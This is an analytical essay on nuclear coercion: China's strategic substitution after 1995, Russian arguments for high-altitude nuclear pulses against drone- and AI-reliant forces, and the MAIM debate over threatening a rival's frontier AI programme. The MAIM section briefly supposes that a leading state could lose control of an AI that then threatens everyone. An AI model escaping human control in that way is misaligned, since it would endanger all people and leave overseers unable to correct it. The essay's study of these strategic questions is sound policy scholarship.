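In the 1990s China's main worry became a war over Taiwan, an island that it claims but does not govern. The United States might intervene, and the Gulf War of 1991 had shown how far ahead its conventional forces were. Cunningham (2022) argues in *Strategic Substitution* that China found a third way to put pressure on a stronger nuclear power, besides threatening first use and building forces that could win outright. It prepared to attack with conventional missiles, cyber operations and anti-satellite weapons, and left the decision to use nuclear weapons to its opponent.

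Her explanation has five steps:

1. A crisis shows leaders that their forces are inadequate for a war they now expect. Cunningham calls this a leverage deficit.
2. The leaders order a search for something that will work quickly and that the opponent will believe.
3. They rule out threatening first use, because they doubt that a nuclear-armed opponent would believe it, and they rule out relying on a conventional build-up alone, because it would take decades.
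4. The armed forces look for weapons that can do serious damage, cross a recognised limit in a war and raise the risk that it turns nuclear.
5. They decide how to use the weapons. They can escalate fast and let the danger get out of hand, which Cunningham calls brinkmanship, or raise the pressure in controlled steps, which she calls calibrated escalation.

China would do something very damaging but non-nuclear, such as disabling American satellites. Like the driver blocked by Schelling's parked car, the United States would then have to choose what to do, whether to accept the damage, fight on conventionally or start a nuclear war. The strategy still depends on the fear of nuclear war, since China would deliberately make one more likely without threatening to start it.

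The first leverage deficit came in 1995, when the United States gave a visa to Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui. China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in protest, and the United States later sent aircraft carriers. In her 2025 talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Cunningham dated China's decision to build a large conventional missile force to December 1995, in the middle of the crisis.

The second came in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. The United States called the bombing a mistake, but China's leaders believed it was deliberate. According to *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, President Jiang Zemin told the military to search urgently for more leverage. The chief of the general staff, Fu Quanyou, said the military had to work out how to "win from a position of inferiority". Small groups of officers studied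 the Kosovo war, in which Serbian militias had defaced NATO web pages. The attack was crude, but it showed that a weak side could cause trouble for an advanced one with few resources. China then began to develop offensive cyber forces. Jiang also approved anti-satellite weapons, and in 2007 China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile.

Cunningham used hundreds of Chinese-language sources, including leaders' biographies and military research publications, and interviewed more than 50 Chinese experts. The timing of China's decisions supports her account over the simpler idea that it acquired each weapon as soon as the technology was ready. Chinese officers had studied "computer virus weapons" since the Gulf War, for example, but China did not pursue them for coercion until after the embassy bombing.

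The conventional missiles fit Cunningham's account less well. China had built short-range ones for export to the Middle East, and the United States pressed it not to sell them. China's missile force, which then had only nuclear weapons, feared that it would have no part in a small war and had been asking for conventional missiles since the late 1980s. The crisis of 1995 therefore led China to expand a programme that had begun for commercial and bureaucratic reasons. Cunningham acknowledges that chance played a part.

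Nobody knows how well the strategy would work, because China has never tried it in a serious crisis. Some of its advantages have shrunk. As China came to depend on computer networks, it grew more afraid of retaliation, and between 2012 and 2014 it moved its cyber forces from brinkmanship to calibrated escalation. Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine had disappointing results, and the United States is replacing a few expensive satellites with large networks of cheaper ones, which are much harder to disable. Attacks on satellites or missile bases could also escalate out of control if they damaged systems that the other side's nuclear forces rely on.

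### Why China did not threaten first use

Strategic substitution explains what China bought after 1995 better than it explains why China made its pledge in 1964. It also assumes that China's leaders thought a first-use threat would not be credible. There are three other possible explanations for the pledge.

Lack of means is the simplest explanation for why China kept to no first use, but it fits the early years better than the later ones. At first China had few warheads and obsolete bombers, so it could hardly have planned limited nuclear use. A 1988 test showed that it could design a battlefield weapon, but it still didn't deploy one.

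China's size is another possible reason for the policy. Its strategy in the 1970s was to lure an invader deep into the country and wear it down with guerrilla warfare. West Germany and Pakistan had no room for this. Cunningham told ChinaTalk that China could expect to survive a conventional invasion, but not necessarily a nuclear war. China's size explains the policy well during the period of the Soviet threat, although by 1980 China was planning to defend its cities instead of giving them up. It does not explain the policy after 1995, because a large territory helps little in a war over Taiwan.

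The broadest explanation is that China's leaders believed nuclear weapons were useful only for deterring other nuclear weapons. Medeiros and Fravel give most weight to these beliefs, along with political and organisational obstacles to changing doctrine. They note in their abstract, published by the Rising Powers Initiative, that the beliefs continued to shape China's strategy after the early 1980s, when it had more money and expertise. Mao's and Deng's authority made the pledge hard for later leaders to change. In the 1990s Zhu Guangya, who had overseen the design of China's nuclear weapons, doubted that threatening first use would work against a nuclear-armed opponent.

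These beliefs were never unanimous. From the late 1980s some officers argued for battlefield nuclear weapons, and in the early 2000s others wanted to attach conditions to the pledge. Cunningham found leaked teaching materials from the missile force that discussed lowering the nuclear threshold, and a dissertation in which an officer considered exploding a nuclear weapon in space if a war over Taiwan went badly. Semafor reported in 2026 that Tong Zhao, an expert on China's nuclear policy, considers its approach not "as philosophically unique as once thought". Like other weak states, China was tempted to make up for its military inferiority with nuclear weapons, but its leaders resisted.

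The war over Kosovo alarmed both Russia and China. Russia widened its conditions for nuclear use, while China invested in missiles and cyber operations. Russia had thousands of non-strategic warheads and very little money, whereas China had few warheads and a fast-growing economy. Russia also worried about an attack on its homeland, and China about American intervention in a war over Taiwan.

China's record shows that conventional inferiority alone does not make a state threaten first use. It also fits poorly with Ven Bruusgaard's expectation of more nuclear threats from states that feel conventionally vulnerable, though she is right that a weaker state may look for conventional alternatives. Finding them takes money and time. China had both, because no enemy invaded while it built its new forces. But having money does not guarantee that a state will choose conventional forces. NATO was richer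 than the Soviet bloc in the 1950s and chose nuclear weapons because they were cheaper.

### Would the pledge hold in a war over Taiwan?

China repeated its no-first-use pledge in a policy paper in late 2025. Outsiders cannot verify the pledge, and China's leaders could abandon it in a few minutes. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Such an attack could happen by accident, because the DF-26, a missile with a range of several thousand kilometres, can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. An American strike on conventional launchers might therefore also destroy nuclear ones.

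The Pentagon judged in 2024 that China would probably consider first use if defeat in Taiwan "gravely threatened" the Communist Party's hold on power. No Chinese plan for this is public, but the estimate is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which a government accepts more nuclear risk the more it would lose by giving way. Chinese leaders who thought defeat would end their rule would have a much stronger motive to break the pledge than they have in peacetime.

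The pledge still has practical effects. Cunningham found that the missile force's official teaching materials described nuclear warnings but no first-use campaign if the enemy ignored them. A leader who ordered a first strike might therefore be asking officers to do something they had never rehearsed. Her evidence on this point is weakest for the past two decades because few such documents are available from that period.

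### The build-up

In July 2026 Kristensen and colleagues estimated that China had about 620 warheads, roughly three times the Pentagon's figure for 2020. They can match the Pentagon's recent estimate of just over 600 only by assuming that up to 160 warheads are meant for new missile silos. China has built about 350 of these silos. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 contain missiles, but commercial satellite images have not shown widespread loading.

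The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China probably has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for that number, but would have to produce more to go far beyond it. The Pentagon earlier projected 1,500 warheads by 2035, a figure that recent reports have left out. Even that would be less than half the current American stockpile. Kristensen and colleagues stress that some past American forecasts were far too high. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that recent estimates have been too low, quoting an American commander who said in 2025 that China had "outpaced every previous estimate".

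Most of the new force looks better suited to retaliation than to limited nuclear use. Kristensen and colleagues assign more than 400 warheads to intercontinental missiles and only about 100 to regional ones. The main silo fields are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. Chinese experts have told Cunningham they fear that new American sensors will find the mobile launchers China used to rely on. Tong Zhao gives a broader political motive, a belief in Beijing that apparent weakness had invited American assertiveness.

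Two developments raise doubts about whether China will keep to no first use. The Pentagon thinks China is probably working on warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, which would suit limited use in the region. China is also building satellites and radars that could let it launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Some Chinese experts have asked whether such a launch would break the pledge. If China launched on a false warning, it would have used nuclear weapons first without meaning to.

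China is probably not expanding its arsenal to make up for weak conventional forces, since the build-up accelerated after 2019, when those forces were stronger than ever. They are now strong enough that American analysts worry a war over Taiwan could end in stalemate or an American defeat. A more secure arsenal could still help China in such a war by making the United States more reluctant to escalate, as the stability-instability paradox suggests.

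Kania (2025), in *The Logic of Strategic Substitution*, observes that China is now expanding its nuclear arsenal, its conventional forces and the weapons it once bought as substitutes, all at once. She suggests watching which of the three China protects if slower economic growth forces it to choose. Cunningham thinks China might stop relying on substitutes and aim to win outright if military AI gave it a large enough advantage on the conventional battlefield.

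## Nuclear weapons against forces equipped with AI

A state that expects to lose a war because its enemy has better AI is in much the same position as NATO was when it expected to lose to a larger army. It can threaten to use nuclear weapons first. It may also hope that a nuclear explosion would disable the machines that give the enemy its advantage. Russia is the obvious example, because it has a large arsenal and trails the United States and China in AI, and because a well-known Russian expert, Vasily Kashin, has made this argument publicly.

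### Russia's position in AI

Russian officials and executives treat AI as a measure of national power. Modern Diplomacy's *Russia Says AI Will Create a New ‘Nuclear Club’ of Global Powers* reports that Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior executive at the state-owned bank Sberbank, compared the few countries that can build their own large language models to a new "nuclear club". Sberbank and the internet company Yandex have built such models, but sanctions and a shortage of computing power hold both companies back.

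At the end of 2025, a monitoring body at Moscow's Higher School of Economics estimated that Russia was three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, according to Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Sokolov is a Ukrainian military analyst, but the estimate comes from a body that the Russian government set up and that had no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

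Russia lags partly because of its hardware. Leading AI developers use chips made with 3-nanometre technology, while Russia hopes that by 2030 it will master 28-nanometre production, which dates from 2011. It therefore depends on foreign chips. In December 2025 the Russian company Delta Computers unveiled what it called the country's most powerful AI platform. It holds up to 20 processors from the American company Nvidia, of a type that sanctions bar from Russia. Sokolov thinks Russia cannot smuggle in enough of these chips to catch up.

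Drones need far less computing power. Russia's V2U reconnaissance drone carries a small commercial Nvidia computer, navigates without satellite signals and can coordinate with other drones. A Russian defence industry source claimed in August 2025 that all new drone models at the front could lock on to a target and finish the attack without an operator.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Dubow (2026) writes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that the drone had no connection to its operator and may have been the first Russian drone to choose a target and detonate using only its own AI. The claim that no human picked the final target comes from Ukrainian investigators, who have an interest in publicising such cases. The researcher Anna Nadibaidze explains in Meduza's *Forget ‘The Terminator’* (2026) why Russia still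 trails Ukraine in military AI but is no less of a threat.

Russia is thus behind in AI but no less dependent on drones. In *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, Shekhovtsov attributes 70 to 80% of casualties on both sides of the war in Ukraine to drones.

### Kashin's argument

Kashin directs a centre for international studies at the Higher School of Economics. In *AI and the New Nuclear Age*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant on 11 October 2026, he argues that there will probably be no "AI revolution" in warfare. He expects AI and drones to be one stage in a larger transformation, and thinks their main effect may be to change how armies use existing weapons, including nuclear ones.

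He starts from the premise that people came to see nuclear weapons as political instruments, and not quite as weapons, because of conditions that held after 1945 and have since disappeared. Cold War armies planned to use non-strategic nuclear weapons to destroy troops and installations, mostly with explosions on or near the ground. These explosions would have done terrible environmental damage for little military gain. With luck, one nuclear artillery shell would have destroyed the position of a single company, usually 100 to 200 soldiers.

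Kashin thinks that drones and AI change this calculation. Armies that rely on them compete mainly for control of the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of frequencies that carries radio, radar and satellite signals. He calls nuclear weapons the most powerful way to win that competition, because an explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disrupt or damage electronics over a wide area. During the Cold War, he writes, the pulse would have interrupted communications and blinded air defences only temporarily. The main combat vehicles were protected against it, which is one reason they were so heavy and expensive. Nuclear weapons might now cancel out the advantage that drones and AI give an army.

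In November Kashin extended the argument to civilian life. He told the radio station Govorit Moskva that a digital economy is far more vulnerable to even very limited nuclear use than the economies of the 1970s and 1980s were. In his view, a single explosion could stop payments and essential services across a huge territory.

Kuzyakin, the drone designer whose column Lenta.ru reported in July, concluded nearly the opposite from the same war, that drones had destroyed people's awe of nuclear weapons. The two views are still compatible. If opponents no longer fear the old nuclear threats, a strategist who wants to restore that fear will look for a kind of nuclear use that a government might really order.

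The evidence supports Kashin on the Cold War, when American studies also found that battlefield nuclear weapons would achieve little and do terrible harm. But early use was unattractive in large part because of the fear of a nuclear reply, and drones have not removed that fear.

### What an electromagnetic pulse does

Two US Army officers explain the effects in *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Radiation from the explosion knocks electrons loose from air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field deflects these electrons, producing the electromagnetic pulse. Very little radiation and no significant blast reach the ground, so the explosion kills nobody directly.

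The pulse does most harm to things that collect a lot of energy, such as antennas, long cables and the large transformers connected to them. A phone collects little, although some of its components are sensitive. Identical devices a few metres apart may fare differently because they are facing different ways, so one phone might keep working while another needs a restart and a third is ruined. Even the working phone would be of little use if the nearest mast had lost power. The explosion can also disturb radio signals passing through the atmosphere, for anything from seconds to hours.

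Radiation from the explosion damages satellites in its direct line of sight. The Earth's magnetic field then traps some of the electrons from the explosion, in some cases for years, and satellites that pass through them wear out early. CSIS gives the example of a satellite designed to last two years that lasts only a couple of months.

Much of this remains uncertain because there have been few tests. The best known is the United States' Starfish Prime of 1962. According to RUSI's *The doomsday weapon Putin could use to cripple the West* (2025), declassified details show that the results surprised the scientists. The following year the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space, so nobody has tried such an explosion on modern electronics. Russian scientists still study the subject. Hendrickx's *Russian research on space nukes and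 alternative counterspace weapons (part 2)* traces most of the recent academic work to a nuclear weapons centre in Sarov and an institute of the Academy of Sciences in Moscow. This research is weak evidence of a plan to attack, since a country would need the same knowledge to protect its own equipment.

### Would it stop an army of drones?

A nuclear weapon's electromagnetic pulse would probably do more damage to an opponent's command system than to its small drones. The drones have short antennas and no long cables, so many would probably survive, though nobody could tell in advance which ones. But an army that uses AI to combine reports from thousands of sensors needs power, data links and computers, and could lose all three for a while.

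AI is also making drones less dependent on radio signals. Engineers gave them the ability to navigate and attack on their own largely because jamming kept cutting the link to the operator. Such a drone can carry on without that link, though it may still fail if the pulse damages its circuits. Kashin's argument fits an army of remotely controlled drones better than one whose drones can finish a mission alone, and both sides in Ukraine have reason to move towards autonomous drones.

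A greater difficulty for Russia is that the pulse would hit its own troops too, whereas NATO's battlefield nuclear weapons in the Cold War would have hit mainly the attacking army. CSIS expects an explosion over the battlefield to disrupt both armies, which helps the side that uses it only if that side relies less on vulnerable electronics. It is not clear that Russia does, because its army also fights mainly with drones, built from commercial parts that it buys in China or obtains despite Western sanctions. Russia would also have more trouble replacing damaged equipment, since it would have to smuggle in many of the chips that NATO could order openly.

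The opponent can also prepare. CSIS recommends testing equipment against the pulse early in its development, keeping spare means of communication and training soldiers to work without radios or satellite navigation. Shielding adds cost and weight, which is a real problem for a cheap drone. But if Cold War armies could protect their tanks, modern ones can protect at least their command posts and their stocks of spare drones. Modern armies already expect to lose many drones. According to Sokolov, Yuri Baluyevsky, the former chief of the Russian General Staff, and the defence analyst Ruslan Pukhov wrote in January 2026 that the future belongs to "cheap, expendable" robotic systems. Such an army would be short of drones after a pulse only until it brought up more, and the weaker side would have to exploit that interval with troops whose own equipment had just failed.

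Russia also has less dangerous ways to fight drones. Kashin himself points out that factories are already mass-producing microwave weapons, lasers and automated guns for this purpose. Russia's Rubicon unit tracks the control signals of Ukrainian drones so that artillery can kill their operators. None of these would disable a whole front at once, but commanders can use them every day without risking a nuclear war.

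### The opponent's reply

A high-altitude explosion is attractive mainly because it kills nobody directly. CSIS considers it less provocative than a nuclear strike on the ground and thinks it might be less likely to cause large-scale escalation. If so, a threat to set one off would be easier to believe than a threat to destroy a city.

But a milder threat also deters less. In the earlier calculation, an attacker with 10 to gain and 990 to lose from nuclear use does not attack if the risk of nuclear use is more than 1%. If the attacker would lose only 90 from a high-altitude explosion, the risk has to exceed 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. The milder threat therefore helps the weaker state only if it is more than ten times as believable.

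The explosion might not seem mild to its victims, either. In 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress warned that many people "may ultimately die" if a pulse shut down much of the electricity grid, because cities could not meet residents' basic needs. Congress has since put several of the commission's recommendations for the grid into effect, though these are unlikely to prevent all loss of life. If one explosion could throw a whole country into chaos, as Kashin's account of the digital economy implies, its government would hardly treat the attack as limited. The threat would then frighten an opponent more, but Russia would also have more reason to fear carrying it out.

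An explosion that affected only the battlefield would do less harm to civilians, but it would also hit Russia's own army. One far from the front would spare that army, but it would be an attack on the homeland of a NATO member, and the alliance could respond with a similar attack on Russia's banks, power stations and mobile networks. If the explosion damaged satellites that NATO's nuclear powers use for warning or command, they could also mistake it for the start of an all-out attack. Schelling's point that nobody knows what follows a first nuclear explosion holds even if the explosion kills no one.

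Russia's conduct in Ukraine suggests that its leaders see this danger. Kashin and Sushentsov (2024), in *Warfare in a New Epoch*, call American satellites the "lynchpin" of Ukrainian reconnaissance, communications and command. They write that Russia had not shot any down because it wanted to avoid escalation. A government that would not destroy one satellite with a conventional missile is unlikely to disable hundreds with a nuclear weapon in a similar war. It might do so if it faced defeat by NATO and the fall of the regime, but it would then be willing to run large nuclear risks whether or not its enemy had better AI.

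### A nuclear weapon against satellites

The United States alleges that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. CSIS writes that in 2024 Russia launched a satellite that could use one. There is no public evidence of a nuclear warhead in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids. Vipin Narang, then a senior Pentagon official for space policy, called the prospective weapon "a threat to satellites operated by countries and companies around the globe".

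For a state that is behind in technology, such a weapon makes more sense than a pulse over the battlefield. Armed forces increasingly use large networks of small commercial satellites, such as Starlink, to connect their troops and drones. Shooting the satellites down one at a time would take many missiles, but one nuclear explosion could damage many of them at once. Commercial operators seldom pay for the shielding that military satellites carry. The weaker side might also lose less, because Russia and most other nuclear powers depend on satellites less than the United States does. Researchers at a Chinese military institute have also studied the problem, publishing a paper on how a nuclear explosion in space would affect satellites like Starlink's.

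The damage would spread well beyond the enemy. CSIS estimates that the first burst of radiation could affect up to 20% of the satellites in low orbit, and the trapped electrons would go on to damage others, including replacements. Russia would lose some of its own satellites and would also harm neutral countries and China, which supplies many of the parts for Russian drones. That makes the weapon hard to use in a regional war, when Russia would need Chinese trade most. The military benefit may shrink as well, since drones like the V2U can already navigate without satellites.

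## Nuclear threats against a rival's frontier AI programme

A state that fears a rival's AI on the battlefield could try to stop the rival from developing it. The target would be the rival's frontier AI, its most capable general-purpose models, and the data centres where companies train them. Strategists worry most about superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, because a country that had it alone might dominate every other. A nuclear-armed state that was behind in AI could threaten to use its nuclear weapons unless the leader stopped development. NATO, Russia and Pakistan mostly used nuclear threats to deter attacks, whereas this threat would be meant to halt AI development by a country that may not have attacked anyone.

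### How far behind the laggards are

In December 2026 the strongest AI models come from American companies, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The gap seems to have been roughly the same in September 2025, when two critics cited in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) thought the United States and China were probably only months apart. Such comparisons miss any better model that a company has built but not released. Russia is much further behind, by three to five years according to the Moscow estimate from the end of 2025.

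A country that is a few months behind can hope to catch up, or to copy or steal what the leader has. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, writes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use. His colleague Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, reports that Chinese experts do not think China is approaching a moment of serious disadvantage. China therefore has little reason at present to risk a nuclear war over AI.

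Russia has less hope than China of catching up. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason than China to attack a rival's programme, because it cannot compete in any other way. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading models. Russia has about seven times as many nuclear warheads as China.

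### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known theory of how laggards would react is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name is a play on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other and survive. The argument has five steps:

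1. One country develops AI that can do AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja call this an "intelligence recursion" and think it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one within months or a few years.
2. Rivals fear for their survival whatever happens next. If the leader controls its AI, it can invent new weapons faster than anyone can copy them. If it loses control, the AI may threaten everybody.
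3. Promises do not reassure the rivals, because nobody could hold the leader to them once it was dominant.
4. The rivals therefore spy on the project and, if it continues, sabotage it.
5. A government that expects this has less reason to try for dominance.

The sabotage would escalate from espionage and hidden interference in training to open cyberattacks, and then to physical strikes on data centres and their power supply. Delaney adds frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers and, as the highest steps, non-strategic nuclear strikes on AI sites, followed by high-altitude nuclear explosions whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across the continental United States.

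Hendrycks and colleagues describe MAIM as the default state of affairs, which governments can make safer but did not have to create. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) offers some theoretical support. It models the United States and China as players in a game where mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, an outcome that neither side gains by leaving on its own. In the model, the possibility of pre-emptive strikes also makes the race less stable.

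There is little sign yet that fear of sabotage is holding anyone back. Hendrycks and Khoja write that most frontier AI companies are planning for AI that does its own research. They could answer that no company has come close enough to superintelligence to provoke an attack, but in that case MAIM is still an untested forecast of how states will behave.

Nuclear weapons have a smaller part in MAIM than the name suggests, since most of its escalation ladder consists of spying and sabotage. They could still help a lagging state by deterring retaliation for its sabotage. A leading state that discovers a cyberattack on its data centres will hesitate to bomb the attacker's bases if the attacker can respond with nuclear weapons. This is another example of the stability-instability paradox, and the lagging state doesn't need to make an explicit nuclear threat.

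### The reply from RAND

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr answered the proposal within weeks, in March 2025. They argued that a threat of sabotage might not persuade the country in the lead to stop, because giving up its AI programme would be about as bad for it as losing the programme to an attack. They also doubted that any government would know enough about its rival's progress to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

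The first objection is strong against sabotage but weaker against a nuclear threat. A saboteur can take away only the programme, whereas a nuclear power can also threaten the leader's bases and cities. This is the best reason for a laggard to want nuclear threats in addition to sabotage, though they work only if the leader believes them.

In his 2026 essay, Mazarr added that neither the United States nor China could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland" without using nuclear weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has a little over 400 warheads on intercontinental missiles. If China fired one at each of 300 American sites, it would use most of them and have few left to deter retaliation. No American president could tell such an attack from an all-out nuclear war. Russia has enough warheads to hit that many sites and keep a large reserve, but it would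 face the same retaliation.

Mazarr counts the whole AI industry, but a laggard might not need to destroy all of it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier models need hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that companies cannot easily put them underground. Blocking the supply of advanced chips could also stop work for months or years. If most training happens at a dozen sites, sabotage or conventional missiles could do a great deal of damage, so nuclear weapons would be unnecessary. If it happens at hundreds, the laggard would need so many nuclear weapons that carrying out the threat would be suicidal.

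An electromagnetic pulse is a possible exception, because a few explosions could affect the entire country. Delaney thinks this could set American AI back by years. But Washington would hardly treat it as a limited strike on computers. Even a conventional missile strike might look nuclear, because according to Delaney, China does not seem to have a long-range missile it could fire at the United States without the Americans suspecting a nuclear warhead.

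Mueller looks at the problem from the leader's side. He expects American nuclear and conventional forces to deter a large attack on the country's AI industry, but thinks an attack below some level would carry little risk of a nuclear response. Hidden sabotage is particularly hard to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish. A threat to retaliate in kind would also work poorly against a laggard, which might gladly lose its own AI industry if the leader lost a stronger one. Quiet sabotage is therefore safer for a laggard, and easier to carry out, than any nuclear threat it could make.

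### How MAIM's defenders answer

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt states to attack even if no one had proposed MAIM. They also deny that threatening sabotage is aggression, since in their view the aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance.

Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) accept that it does not work like nuclear deterrence. A state keeps nuclear weapons to retaliate after an attack, but under MAIM it would strike before a rival's AI is ready. Nobody has to prove who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of losing a project can discourage a government even if it never learns who was responsible. If the state leading the AI race continues anyway, it has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and other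 states can infer its intentions from its refusal to negotiate.

These points are a reasonable defence of sabotage, but they do not apply to nuclear threats. Sabotage can be anonymous, reversible and small, but a nuclear strike is none of these, so the laggard would have to plan for retaliation after all. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to escalate slowly so that each step serves as a warning. The highest steps work as a warning only if the leader believes that the laggard would take them.

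### How likely is it?

Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and estimates how likely each is, assuming the earlier ones are true. He uses the United States as the leader and China as the laggard.

| Premise | Estimated probability | A main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | Even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence |
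| China then attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months | About 60% | China fears escalation and has no clear point at which to act |
| The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | It may carry on in protected or scattered data centres |

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The figures are personal estimates and are not fully independent because, as Delaney says, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back hard. The breakdown still helps by showing that MAIM can fail in several places even if each premise is more likely than not.

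The 25% covers every kind of attack, and Delaney thinks each step up the ladder is much less likely than the one below. He does not estimate the nuclear steps separately, but his reasoning implies that their probability is far below 25%. He also expects that a determined China could do fairly well without nuclear weapons. The two countries are only months apart, so a six-month delay might be enough for China to catch up.

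### An invasion is visible, a training run is not

In the earlier cases, both sides could usually see the event that would trigger the threat. NATO would have known that Soviet tanks had crossed into West Germany. Pakistan's thresholds are vague, but its government would know if it had lost a large part of its territory or its air force. Training an AI model is harder to observe because it is a calculation that runs for weeks inside a building. Satellites can show how big the building is and roughly how much power it uses, but not what the chips are computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge. Some of that progress may come from a better algorithm, which satellite images wouldn't show.

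Even with perfect spying, a state would not know when to act. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", with some abilities far ahead of others. The leader in AI could add a little more computing power each month without ever giving its rivals an obvious reason to respond. The Dutch had raised a similar objection to NATO's plans of 1957, but NATO could have measured a Soviet advance in kilometres, whereas there is no agreed unit for progress in AI.

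Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. They argue that disruption is clearly warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems is designing its own successors without human help. But companies are handing over research to AI gradually, so it is unclear exactly when the line is crossed. Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that the recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years according to most projections.

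They also argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where the limit is. NATO was also deliberately vague about its threshold after 1967. But in both examples the defender knows when the harm has happened, because the power fails or tanks cross the border, and only its response is uncertain. A state that was behind in AI could not reliably observe the harm, so both the harm and the response would be uncertain.

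A laggard could therefore threaten too early or too late. Few would believe that a government would fight a nuclear war over a project that might achieve little. But if the laggard waits, the leader might already have used its AI to build better defences. Mazarr notes that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone attacks it could then prevent an attack.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja suggest ways to verify where advanced chips are and to use AI to inspect data centres. But a leading country that thinks its rivals may bomb its data centres has a reason to hide them. Mueller points out that a country cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures a rival.

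### Stopping a programme is compellence

A threat to make a rival halt work it has already begun is compellence, which Schelling thought harder than deterrence. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help with it, first in a 2013 article and later in the book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. They used a dataset of 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded a change from another, backed by the possibility of force. They counted a threat as a success only if the target gave in without a serious fight. States with nuclear weapons succeeded about a fifth of the time and states without them about a third. After adjusting for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made such threats more effective.

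They explain that a threat tends to work when the state making it can simply take what it wants, or can punish a refusal without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and using them has serious consequences for the user.

Other scholars disputed the finding. Matthew Kroenig studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and concluded that the side with the larger arsenal won more often. Sechser and Fuhrmann objected that his data mixed deterrence with compellence. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had earlier found that nuclear states did better in crises, mainly against opponents without nuclear weapons. Selection is also a problem, because nuclear states may make their demands in harder cases, and weak opponents may give in before anyone makes a threat that a dataset could record. Few of the 210 threats mentioned nuclear weapons.

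For a country behind in AI, the choice between these studies matters little, because none suggests that a nuclear threat would give it much of an advantage over the United States. Such a threat would add little if Sechser and Fuhrmann are right. On Kroenig's account, the state with the larger arsenal would have the advantage, and the United States has several times as many warheads as China. Russia could expect at best an even contest. Beardsley and Asal's result does not help either country, because the United States also has nuclear weapons.

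AI differs from most of the cases in the data because a laggard only has to destroy a data centre, not seize it, and nuclear weapons can do that. This removes one of the two obstacles that Sechser and Fuhrmann describe, but the laggard would still face the consequences of using them.

In the Cuban missile crisis, the best-known success of nuclear compellence, the United States stopped a programme already under way, as a country threatening a rival's AI programme would try to do. But American aircraft had photographed the missile sites and could watch the Soviet Union dismantle them. The United States also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and it secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. A country that is behind in AI could not photograph a rival's model and, without inspectors, would have no proof that the rival had stopped work on it.

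A laggard can use nuclear threats more convincingly if it lets the leader build its AI and then resists any attempt to exploit that AI. James Fearon, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a state can counter coercion on important matters "with nuclear risk or piecemeal nuclear use". Such a threat would be deterrence, with a visible trigger and a clear defensive purpose. It works only if the laggard's arsenal can survive whatever the leader's AI makes possible.

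### When the prize is very large

In the earlier calculation, an attacker that could gain G and lose N held back only if the risk of nuclear use was greater than G/(G + N). Here the leader in AI takes the attacker's place, because the threat is meant to change its behaviour, and G becomes the value it places on AI dominance.

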